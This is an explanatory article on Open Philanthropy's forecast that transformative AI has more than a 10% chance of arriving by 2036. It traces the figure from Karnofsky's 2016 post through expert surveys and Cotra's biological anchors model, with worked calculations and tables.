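# Open Philanthropy's 2021 case for a more than ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036

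## What was claimed in 2021, and where the number and the date came from

In August and September 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published blog posts on when artificial intelligence (AI) might change the world as deeply as the industrial revolution did. He called such AI "transformative AI", and put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The posts summarised hundreds of pages of technical research, much of it by Open Philanthropy's staff.

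Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. Its grants support causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform, farm animal welfare and, since 2015, AI safety. Karnofsky co-founded the organisation, led it for many years and left in 2024.

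### The three probabilities

The posts belong to a series on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, about the idea that the twenty-first century could be the most important one humanity will ever have, most likely because advanced AI leads to explosive growth and scientific progress. The roadmap of the collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, groups four posts under forecasting. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, dated 17 August 2021, Karnofsky asks how strong the evidence must be before anyone should believe such a forecast. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* he examines trends in AI and the opinions of AI researchers. A third post explains the method of "biological anchors", which compares the computation needed to train an AI system with what brains and evolution have used. In the last, *AI Timelines*, he brings these arguments together and considers why no expert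 consensus exists. All four rely on definitions from a post of 10 August, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*.

Karnofsky states the claim most plainly in his summary post. He sees "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036 (15 years away at the time), a "~50%" chance by 2060, and a "~2/3" chance by 2100. Two of the other posts word the claim a little more loosely, saying he expects "something PASTA-like enough to qualify" as transformative AI. PASTA is his name for AI that automates research.

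The three probabilities are cumulative, so the later two include the 10% for the years up to 2036. Only the 2036 figure is a lower bound, so a person who believed 12% and a person who believed 30% could both accept it. If it is treated as exactly 10%, the three figures imply that the yearly chance of arrival, given none so far, is about 0.7% up to 2036, about 2.4% from 2036 to 2060, and about 1% for the rest of the century. Karnofsky's forecast therefore puts the most weight on the middle of the century, with arrival by 2036 as its early tail. It leaves a third of the probability for later centuries or never. In the burden-of-proof post, Karnofsky says that the long record of steady economic growth makes him sceptical of "very imminent" forecasts, by which he means forecasts for 2036 and earlier.

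The thesis of the series depends more on the 2100 figure than on the 2036 one. Karnofsky gives at least a 50% chance that, if transformative AI arrives this century, humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a civilisation across the galaxy that stays stable for billions of years. Multiplying these two chances by the two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives about 17%, near the bottom of the 15–30% he claims for this being the most important century in one sense or another. The calculation doesn't use the 2036 figure, though an early date bears on how urgently a funder should act.

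Karnofsky presented the estimate as his own, calling it "my overall conclusion", and published it on Cold Takes, a blog he kept outside his work for Open Philanthropy. In an October 2024 reading list that includes the series, Open Philanthropy said that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagree. But the estimate was also connected to the organisation's work. Karnofsky jointly ran Open Philanthropy, disclosed this beneath his table of evidence, and explained that the organisation had produced many of the underlying reports to inform its "longtermist" grantmaking, meaning grants chosen for their effect on the far future.

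### What would count

Karnofsky had defined transformative AI twice before 2021, in a single post. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives first a rough version: AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the one that farming or industry brought about. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he adds a more detailed version, which any one of three conditions satisfies:

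- AI systems can perform, without human help, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other technology, and that technology ultimately becomes widely credited as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of all wages, or both.
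- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Neither version strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He used the detailed one for his forecast but admitted that it was "far from precise". An observer could check only one of the three conditions at the time, the one about jobs, because the other two require a later judgment about what drove a historical change.

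The 2021 definition of transformative AI was looser: "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", with the industrial revolution, the agricultural revolution and the emergence of humans as earlier examples of such a change. The rough 2016 definition required a transition to occur, while the 2021 definition requires only that the AI be powerful enough to cause one. A system that governments kept locked away could therefore meet the 2021 definition but not the 2016 one. In a footnote, Karnofsky refers readers to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, for a fuller definition.

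In 2021, the transformative AI Karnofsky mostly has in mind is PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI systems that can "essentially automate all of the human activities" needed to speed up progress in science and technology. It may be one system or many. Karnofsky imagines, for instance, some AIs trained to write papers, others trained to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs that assign the work. The word "all" matters because he expects a feedback loop. Computers already help with research, but new ideas still depend on human minds, whose number grows slowly. Systems that could do every step could also find cheaper ways to make more of themselves. More systems would produce more ideas, some of which would yield still more systems, and the cycle would speed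 up in a way that today's growth does not.

Two further milestones come from the evidence he used. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey, mentioned in the 2016 post, used the same name for an easier milestone, AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the milestone in another Open Philanthropy report, Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which defines it as a program, or several programs, able to perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more than a human would cost. Laundry and bricklaying therefore count towards HLMI in the 2017 sense but not towards AGI.

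AI could automate most research without automating most jobs. AI systems might read the literature, propose hypotheses, write the code and analyse the results, while people still do some of the laboratory work and nurses, builders and teachers everywhere keep jobs that no machine can do. This would not count as HLMI, and it would not count as AGI either, because teaching is cognitive work. It would also fail the 2016 condition about jobs, and it would meet the condition about scientists only if the systems covered every function in some field and the resulting technology went on to transform the world. PASTA, read strictly, requires automating all the activities of research, and if everything has to wait for people at one step, that step limits the speed of the whole process.

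But the 2036 claim requires only something "PASTA-like enough". If the steps left to humans cause little delay and discoveries come several times faster, these systems would meet the 2021 wording, and would meet the rough 2016 definition once the world had visibly changed. Karnofsky meant to include such cases. One of his examples of transformative AI that falls short of AGI is a system that analyses papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, with a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution. Whether the hard case counts therefore depends on how much faster research goes, and he gave no number for that in either 2016 or 2021. Because HLMI and AGI both require more than PASTA, he considers the probabilities forecast for them, if anything, too low for his purpose.

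### The post of May 2016

Karnofsky had made nearly the same claim five years before the series. On 6 May 2016, as Open Philanthropy prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, he wrote that transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving within the next 20 years. He defined this as a probability of at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". Robustness here means how well a number would stand up to more research. He was fairly, though not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would end with an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would end with at least 1%. He wrote that if he had not held this view, AI would probably still have been a focus of the organisation, but a lower priority than he was planning to make it.

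Karnofsky began with surveys of experts, most of which he thought were badly flawed. The most useful appeared in a 2014 paper by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked several groups of researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, in the easier sense of machines that can do most human professions. Karnofsky relied on the group labelled TOP100. Its median answer for the 10% chance was 2024 and its mean was 2034, which was only just inside his 20-year window. The group's dates for a 90% chance also fell well within the next 200 years. However, he thought the respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He also thought their dates might be too early, because people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually keen on the technology, or too late, because they may have extrapolated from past progress without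 allowing for the money and researchers then pouring into the field.

He found trends even less useful. The closest thing to a useful extrapolation was the old question of when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. He read a review by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser as suggesting that this might already have happened, and in any case had a reasonable chance of happening within 20 years. The review also gave several reasons why this had "very limited relevance" to forecasting what AI could do.

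Karnofsky relied mostly on private conversations. His main technical advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three machine learning researchers early in their careers. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by carefully comparing causes. He wanted to learn from them how many separate discoveries transformative AI would need. Each human skill, from reading papers to planning experiments, might depend on its own algorithm, and researchers would have to find these one at a time. Or the brain might use a small set of methods over and over, and a few general breakthroughs would let AI do a very wide range of work. He thought neuroscience and AI research were both compatible with either possibility.

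Recent results made the second picture look more plausible to Karnofsky than the history of AI had. Deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks to fit very complex models to data, had spread from one problem to the next. In a standard image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. A single system had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people do, without being tuned for each game. He saw a "live possibility" that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar breadth, would be enough for transformative AI.

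To test this, the advisers drew up a document listing "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that humans can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy hosted a meeting of the three advisers and three more early-career researchers, and all six continued refining the list. Karnofsky gathered from their discussions that it was not clear there were many such problems, that many might share a solution, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error or new discoveries about the brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where anyone could name difficult steps that involved slow experiments and regulatory obstacles. He added that the combined views of the people working on the document would imply at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

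The threshold Karnofsky announced in 2016 is the figure he took from his advisers' opinions, so it is largely the judgement of a few young researchers in one social circle, backed by a survey that he himself distrusted. He called the group unrepresentative, conceded that the conversations were undocumented, and wrote that he could not realistically expect the post to be highly convincing to outsiders. He had also discussed the conclusion with a significant number of other AI researchers and saw few signs that they found it unreasonable, though those talks were confidential and often short.

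He said his estimate would have fallen below 10% if the list of core problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had reached a different conclusion. Both of these main tests depended on the same small group of people. As secondary evidence, he named surveys with a much later date for the 10% chance, and trends showing that computers were still several decades from matching the brain's raw processing power. He had found none of this, and he doubted that his estimate could fall below 10% without at least another six to twelve months of work.

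Karnofsky also explained why his case differed from "Pascal's mugging", an argument he had previously attacked, in which someone demands action on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. He said he could tell 10% from smaller probabilities, and did not assign 10% to everything that sounded futuristic. He gave 5% or less to competitive stem-cell meat within 20 years, and the same to a pill or protein that worked against a broad range of cancers as well as the drug Gleevec works against its own target. It is unclear whether a person can reliably distinguish 10% from 5% on a question of this kind. Karnofsky wrote in the same post that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood, and that the attempt might be futile.

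### How 2036 became the year

The date 2036 comes from a statement Karnofsky made in 2016, which looked 20 years ahead. No analysis of AI had singled out that year. Davidson says he focused on 2036 in his report, published on 25 March 2021, "for concreteness and historical reasons". The historical reason was Karnofsky's statement, since using the same year let readers compare the two figures. Karnofsky used 2036 again in August 2021, though it was now only 15 years away.

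The 2016 post gave a chance of "at least 10%", which became "more than 10%" in 2021. Some later accounts use the 2021 wording for the 2016 post as well. Open Philanthropy's 2024 reading list, for example, describes the 2016 argument as one for a chance above 10% by 2036. By 2021, five years had passed without transformative AI. If the chance in 2016 had been exactly 10%, spread evenly over the period, about 7.6% would have been left for the remaining 15 years. Repeating the threshold in 2021 therefore raised the estimate slightly, unless the true figure had been comfortably above 10% from the start. We can't tell which happened, because the 2016 figure was only a lower bound.

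The threshold and the date were older than every Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky cited in 2021 except Muehlhauser's review of past AI forecasts, which the 2016 post had already relied on. The newer reports set out the case in a form that outsiders could criticize. Karnofsky recounts that he and some colleagues had suspected for years that this might be the most important century, and wanted to look for a fatal flaw before acting on the idea too much. When they tried to discuss it with AI researchers and economists, they found that they could not state the case clearly enough to give anyone a fair chance to refute it. So they commissioned long reports, published them and paid for expert review. Machine learning researchers reviewed the work on biological anchors, economists reviewed the work on explosive growth, and academics in probability and related subjects reviewed Davidson's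 work. Two of the reports, one projecting economic history forward and one on past AI forecasts, had no such review. Karnofsky concluded that the hypothesis had survived, and he believed it more strongly than before.

Open Philanthropy held a view, made grants based on it, commissioned research to test it, and then judged the results, which raises the suspicion that its earlier view shaped the conclusion. Karnofsky describes an imagined sceptic who sees the whole discussion as a story that smart people tell themselves, with charts and numbers to rationalise it, and he admits that he has sometimes felt the same way. Davidson writes that he sometimes used judgements about what probability of AGI by a given year was reasonable to constrain his model's inputs, adjusting each to the other until both seemed sensible. With this method, an earlier figure could influence the new one even if the analyst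 was not biased. Karnofsky was among the colleagues who commented on Davidson's report.

The ten percent threshold stayed the same between 2016 and 2021, but its main support changed. The larger survey by Grace and colleagues replaced the one by Müller and Bostrom. Both cases used Muehlhauser's review of past false alarms, and the 2016 remarks about how strong an argument the claim needed grew into a post and several reports. The core open problems, which had been the main support in 2016, do not appear in Karnofsky's 2021 table. The table instead includes biological anchors, which developed from the comparison between computers and brains. That comparison had seemed to provide little evidence in 2016, but the roadmap in Cold Takes calls biological anchors "the main factor in my specific forecasts".

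A sceptic will take this to mean that the number came first and the reasons were replaceable. It is fair to reply that Cotra's method estimates what it would take to *train* a model as large as a brain on the hardest tasks humans do, which is a richer question than when a computer matches the brain's speed, and that similar answers from two quite different approaches are some evidence. The reports also did not all produce the expected result. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was about 8%, below the threshold the head of his organisation had published, and he published it. The more serious weakness is the form of the claim, because "more than 10%" would have survived almost any result except a clear finding of a few percent or less. Its survival is therefore only modest evidence that the test was hard.

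### The inputs

Karnofsky sorted his evidence into two kinds. The first is probability estimates of transformative AI by a given year. The second is angles on the burden of proof, which concern how surprising the claim should seem at the outset, and so how good the estimates have to be to be taken seriously.

**Probability estimates**

- *Expert survey:* Grace and colleagues' 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers on the arrival of HLMI.
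- *Biological anchors:* Cotra's 2020 draft report on when the computation to train transformative AI becomes affordable ("Bio Anchors"), which draws on a report by Joe Carlsmith about the computing power of the brain.

**Angles on the burden of proof**

- *The odds against any one century:* the essay *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* and a reply to it, on how unlikely any given century is to be the most important.
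- *Semi-informative priors:* Davidson's report on what decades of effort without success imply, before anyone looks at the details of AI.
- *Economic growth:* a second report by Davidson, on whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100, and David Roodman's projection of long-run economic history.
- *Past predictions:* Muehlhauser's review of earlier AI forecasts and of how overexcited they really were.

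The distinction between the two kinds is not sharp. A later critique, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, counts nine in-depth pieces behind the table and finds that only three seem to give numerical forecasts for the year of transformative AI: the survey, Bio Anchors and Davidson's report on semi-informative priors. Karnofsky could have listed Davidson's report among the estimates, where it would have been the lowest of the three. He placed it with the burden of proof instead and treated its figures as a starting point to be adjusted by other evidence, so a result below his threshold did not count against his claim.

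## The expert survey: about twenty percent by 2036

Karnofsky would have liked to extrapolate from the progress of AI itself. *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* describes a hypothetical world in which AI passes a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-worthy research, so that anyone could estimate when the last step would come. Karnofsky doubts that progress will look like this, since computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat. He also knew of no scale of AI ability that experts would accept. One researcher friend would call a new result huge while another called it minor. Surveys offered a way around this problem, because if each researcher was privately making such an extrapolation, averaging many answers might cancel out their individual errors.

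*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the survey he considered the best of its kind. The researchers wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research, and 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted (21%) responded. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, but Karnofsky published the first version of his claim in the survey's first week, so he could not have taken his figure from the results.

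Most respondents gave forecasts for HLMI, which covers every task that human workers do. A random subset instead gave forecasts for "full automation of labor", the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. In one form, respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. In the other, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, because a person who sees a 50% chance within 25 years should give 25 years from now as the 50% date.

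### From the answers to one curve

Each respondent supplied three points, and Grace and colleagues needed a chance for every year. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which is a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, and chose the parameters that brought the curve as close as possible to the three points. Then they averaged the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

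Here $F_i(t)$ is the chance, on respondent $i$'s fitted curve, that HLMI arrives within $t$ years, and $N$ is the number of respondents. This average can hide wide disagreement. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 2% chance within 20 years and the other half gave it 38%, the average would be 20%, even though no respondent gave that figure.

The averaged curve reaches 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. The paper's text gives no figure for 2036, so readers have to take it from the graph at $t = 20$. Karnofsky, who credits the reading to Bio Anchors as well as himself, puts it at about 20%, with about 50% by 2060 and about 70% by 2100. A straight line between the two published points gives 22% for 2036, and a reading of 25% would also be close, but these differences hardly matter for a claim of "more than 10%".

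### The same forecast in other words

The wording of the question affected the forecasts far more. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2061, of automating the job of AI researcher by about 2104, and of full automation of labour by about 2138. Cotra treats both later dates as inconsistent with the first, in a passage of Bio Anchors that Karnofsky quotes in a footnote. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should soon be able to do every job, including AI research.

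The curve for full automation reaches 10% after 20 years, in 2036. This second wording lowers the survey's figure from about 20% to 10%, which is Karnofsky's threshold. If the two wordings count equally, the chance by 2036 is about 15%.

Even the 10% depends on how one combines the answers. Among respondents who named a year for a 10% chance of full automation, the median answer was 2066, 50 years away. The averaged curve reaches 10% three decades sooner because a few respondents gave high probabilities of early automation, which pull up the average even though most of the probabilities were tiny. The typical respondent put the chance of full automation by 2036 well below 10%.

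The date for AI research would also count against Karnofsky's forecast if taken at face value. Automating AI research is only part of what PASTA requires, yet respondents put it 43 years later than machines that can do everything. Karnofsky thought that the HLMI forecasts, if anything, understated the probability of PASTA.

Grace and colleagues asked about AI researcher as one of several jobs, along with truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, and asked about all occupations at the end of that list. Both late dates therefore come from the same series of questions about jobs, so they are not two independent signs of confusion.

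### Had the respondents thought about it?

Karnofsky concludes from the late dates that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions". He considers the survey consistent with his own probabilities, "though potentially not very informative". That seems fair, because when a change of wording moves the answer by 77 years, one version could easily match his forecast by luck. Averaging the answers doesn't help, because it cancels errors that differ from person to person, and everyone who got a particular wording would share its effect.

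His explanation is less well supported than his conclusion. When Grace and colleagues asked how much respondents had thought about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal", 28% a moderate amount, and 33% little or very little. Most respondents, then, said they had thought about the question at least a moderate amount, though they may never have worked out a probability.

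The 77-year gap is between the answers of two groups, and no respondent gave both dates. Because respondents were assigned at random, the groups would presumably have agreed if they had understood the questions to mean the same thing. But each person may have had a considered answer to the question as they understood it.

The best evidence for Karnofsky's reading comes from the two forms of the HLMI question, which differ only in whether respondents were given fixed years or fixed probabilities. A regression by Grace and colleagues implies that respondents given fixed probabilities expected a wait for HLMI about 29% shorter than those given fixed years. No special reading of "task" or "occupation" can explain that difference. But psychologists had already found the same effect in other forecasts, so it may reflect how people handle probabilities more than how little these respondents cared.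 Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, and averaged the two.

The gap between tasks and jobs has several other possible explanations. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who report the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know the cause, but they point to differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other version first asked about four particular jobs, then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has pictured machines getting better at tasks in general.

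Respondents could also have thought that people will always prefer a human in certain roles. But the gap remained in the 2023 survey, even though its questions were meant to exclude this explanation. They asked respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human (serving on a jury, for example) and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Asking about occupations sometimes produced earlier dates than asking about HLMI. In the 2016 survey, the 50% dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgeons. The later dates were for AI researchers and for "all occupations". Respondents may have thought their own job was unusually hard to automate, or that it involves more than a set of separate tasks. For one research task, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, the 50% date was about 2059.

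Self-selection cannot easily explain the gap, since both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but it could have shifted all the dates. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), points out that the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and was the most eager to answer. Grace and colleagues reduced this risk by inviting every author at two general conferences and leaving the topic out of the invitation. Their respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than a sample of people who did not reply, but neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's HLMI date. Region did predict it. The 50% date was 30 years away for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had been undergraduates in North America. However, each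 region's share was similar among respondents and non-respondents.

Walsh's survey gave median dates of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine learning researchers on the same measure. Grace and colleagues called his question almost identical to theirs and took the close dates as a sign that their result was robust. But Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier milestone, which covers only *most* professions, so his experts were somewhat more cautious than the dates suggest.

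The respondents' predictions of smaller advances are another check on how carefully they answered. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the survey's 32 milestones and found that the 2016 respondents had placed six too early and six too late, which is an impressive record. But when a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions in 2022, they predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although by Alexander's grading a program had reached that standard in 2019. They also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them about three months later.

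Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right, such as a few for something easy, five or ten for something harder, and about fifty for something very hard. In 2016 those guesses happened to be about right. He admits that his grading involved some judgement, and answers about poker may be weak evidence about forecasts of HLMI. Still, it is hard to believe that people who overlooked a three-year-old result had worked out their dates carefully.

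So Karnofsky was probably right that many answers were rough, but that is no reason to discount one wording rather than the other. He reports the HLMI dates as the survey's forecast and treats the later dates from the other wording as a sign of carelessness. A sceptic could do the reverse, arguing that people who had just considered surgeons and shop assistants gave the more concrete answer.

### The later rounds

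A survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), made little difference. Researchers as a group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A small panel who had also answered the earlier survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

The larger shift came after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues put the questions to authors from six venues in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, ran the next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

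| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

For the mid-2030s, the 2023 answers again depend on the question. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) shows the HLMI curve reaching 20% in 2031. A straight line from there to 50% in 2047 gives about 29% by 2036, which is higher than in 2016. The curve for full automation reaches 10% in 2037, almost the same as in the 2016 survey, so that version shows no increase in the chance by 2036.

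The unprocessed answers are further apart still. Adamczewski reports what respondents said when the survey fixed the years:

| Chance of arrival | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | Full automation, mean | Full automation, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years (2033) | 18.3% | 10% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Within 20 years (2043) | 34.7% | 30% | 12.3% | 2% |

He recommends pooling the two wordings and taking the median respondent, which moves the 20% date to 2048. The 2023 survey's probability for 2036 would then be considerably less than 20%. He has only moderate confidence in the pooling and very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, so this is an alternative reading rather than a correction. He also found that the HLMI dates had been reported far more widely than the others, so people who know the survey only from its headline may not have seen the other dates.

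Measured in years, the gap between the expected dates for HLMI and full automation was smaller in the 2024 round than in any earlier one, partly because both dates had come closer. But the ratio between the two waits had grown, from 2.7 in 2016 (122 years for full automation against 45 for HLMI) to about four by the end of 2024 (74 years against 18). The response rate had dropped to 10%. According to Portfolio, the researchers thought staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the survey samples from.

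## Biological anchors: when enough computation becomes affordable

Karnofsky learned from the survey what researchers expected, but not why. Bio Anchors, the input he relied on most, is a calculation with every assumption written down, so a reader who disagrees with a number can replace it and see how much the forecast date changes.

Cotra released her report in September 2020 with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. She wrote that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread the main graphs on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

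*Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide to Cotra's report by the research group Epoch AI, explains that she asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a single "transformative model", one that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. She concentrated on computation because it seemed the most likely bottleneck. Researchers had proposed many of the successful methods of the 2010s decades earlier, but got good results from them only when they had far more computing power. Computation is also easy to count in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about $10^{23}$ of them.

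### How much computation training would take

A neural network learns by trial and error. It starts in a random state, attempts a task, and after each attempt the training program slightly adjusts its internal settings, or parameters. In Cotra's main estimates, the computation this takes is the product of three numbers:

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

$F$ is the computation the network performs per "subjective second", which is the time the network takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). $H$ is the length of one attempt in subjective seconds, and $D$ is the number of attempts.

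Cotra based the size of the network on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Karnofsky explains that Cotra then assumed a network about ten times as large, in case artificial networks use their size less efficiently than brains do. By this measure, the largest language models of 2021 were less than 1% as big as a human brain.

Based on measurements of language models, Cotra assumed that the number of attempts grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A network ten times as large then needs about 6.3 times as many attempts, and each second of each attempt takes ten times as much computation, so the total computation rises about 63 times. Allowing for inefficiency by assuming a larger network therefore raises the total more than proportionally.

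The length of an attempt is the hardest number to estimate. Cotra called it the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. That might be the length of a sentence if the task is to answer true-or-false questions about it, but could be months if the task is to plan a research project, because a bad plan may look fine until the results come in.

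Cotra did not know which biological comparison was right, so she divided 90% of her probability among six hypotheses about how much computation would be needed. She reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low.

| Hypothesis | What training would have to match | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
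| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network, with attempts of 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with attempts lasting years | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-like network, with attempts of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-like network, with attempts of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
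| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

These figures combine biological evidence with judgement. The biological evidence alone gave about $10^{27}$ for the lifetime hypothesis, but at that level there would have been a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used enough computation to be transformative. AlphaStar wasn't transformative, so Cotra raised the estimate. For evolution, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The highest estimate is ten trillion times the lowest.

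### What a developer could afford

The other half of the calculation is the computation available to the best-funded developer in year $Y$:

$$A(Y) = S(Y) \times h(Y) \times a(Y)$$

Here $S$ is the money a developer will spend on one training run, $h$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and $a$ is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result since 2020. Multiplying by $a$ converts the computation to its equivalent with 2020 algorithms, so readers can compare $A$ directly with the table.

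Cotra expected spending to climb quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a ceiling she justified with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall. She also expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between the hypotheses.

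Karnofsky writes that in 2021, training a network ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Even if developers can one day spend a trillion dollars on a training run, better chips and algorithms will still have to cut the cost by a factor of a million.

### The figure for 2036

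The forecast for a year is the chance that the affordable computation is at least as great as the required computation, averaged over the hypotheses:

$$P(Y) = \sum_i w_i \, \Pr\big(C_i \le A(Y)\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on hypothesis $i$, and the 10% that Cotra held back adds nothing.

A rough version of this for 2036 fits on the back of an envelope. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected all the trends together to multiply the affordable computation by about 3.6 a year. Starting from GPT-3 and running for 16 years, that gives

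$$A(2036) \approx 10^{23} \times 3.6^{16} \approx 10^{32}$$

(This uses one constant rate. Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5 a year, so the example counts on the faster growth she expected before then.)

At $10^{32}$ FLOP, computation is 10,000 times the lifetime requirement, so nearly all of that hypothesis's 5% weight counts toward the probability that this much is enough. The central short-horizon estimate is also $10^{32}$ FLOP, so about half of its 15% weight counts, which brings the probability to 12 or 13%. The central genome estimate is 10 times larger than $10^{32}$ FLOP and the medium-horizon one 300 times larger, but both distributions are wide, and their lower ends would add a few percentage points. The long-horizon and evolution hypotheses add almost nothing.

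The full calculation gives a slightly higher probability. Cotra's best guess was 18% by 2036, and she thought anything from about 2% to about 45% was defensible. Epoch AI gives her results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raises the 2036 figure to 35%.

For 2036, Karnofsky's table of evidence gives only "more than 10%". That is true of the best guess, which was 18%, but the defensible range went as low as 2%. Including both figures would have told readers more about the support for the 2036 claim than repeating the "more than 10%" in the claim itself.

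### Affordable training as a latest date

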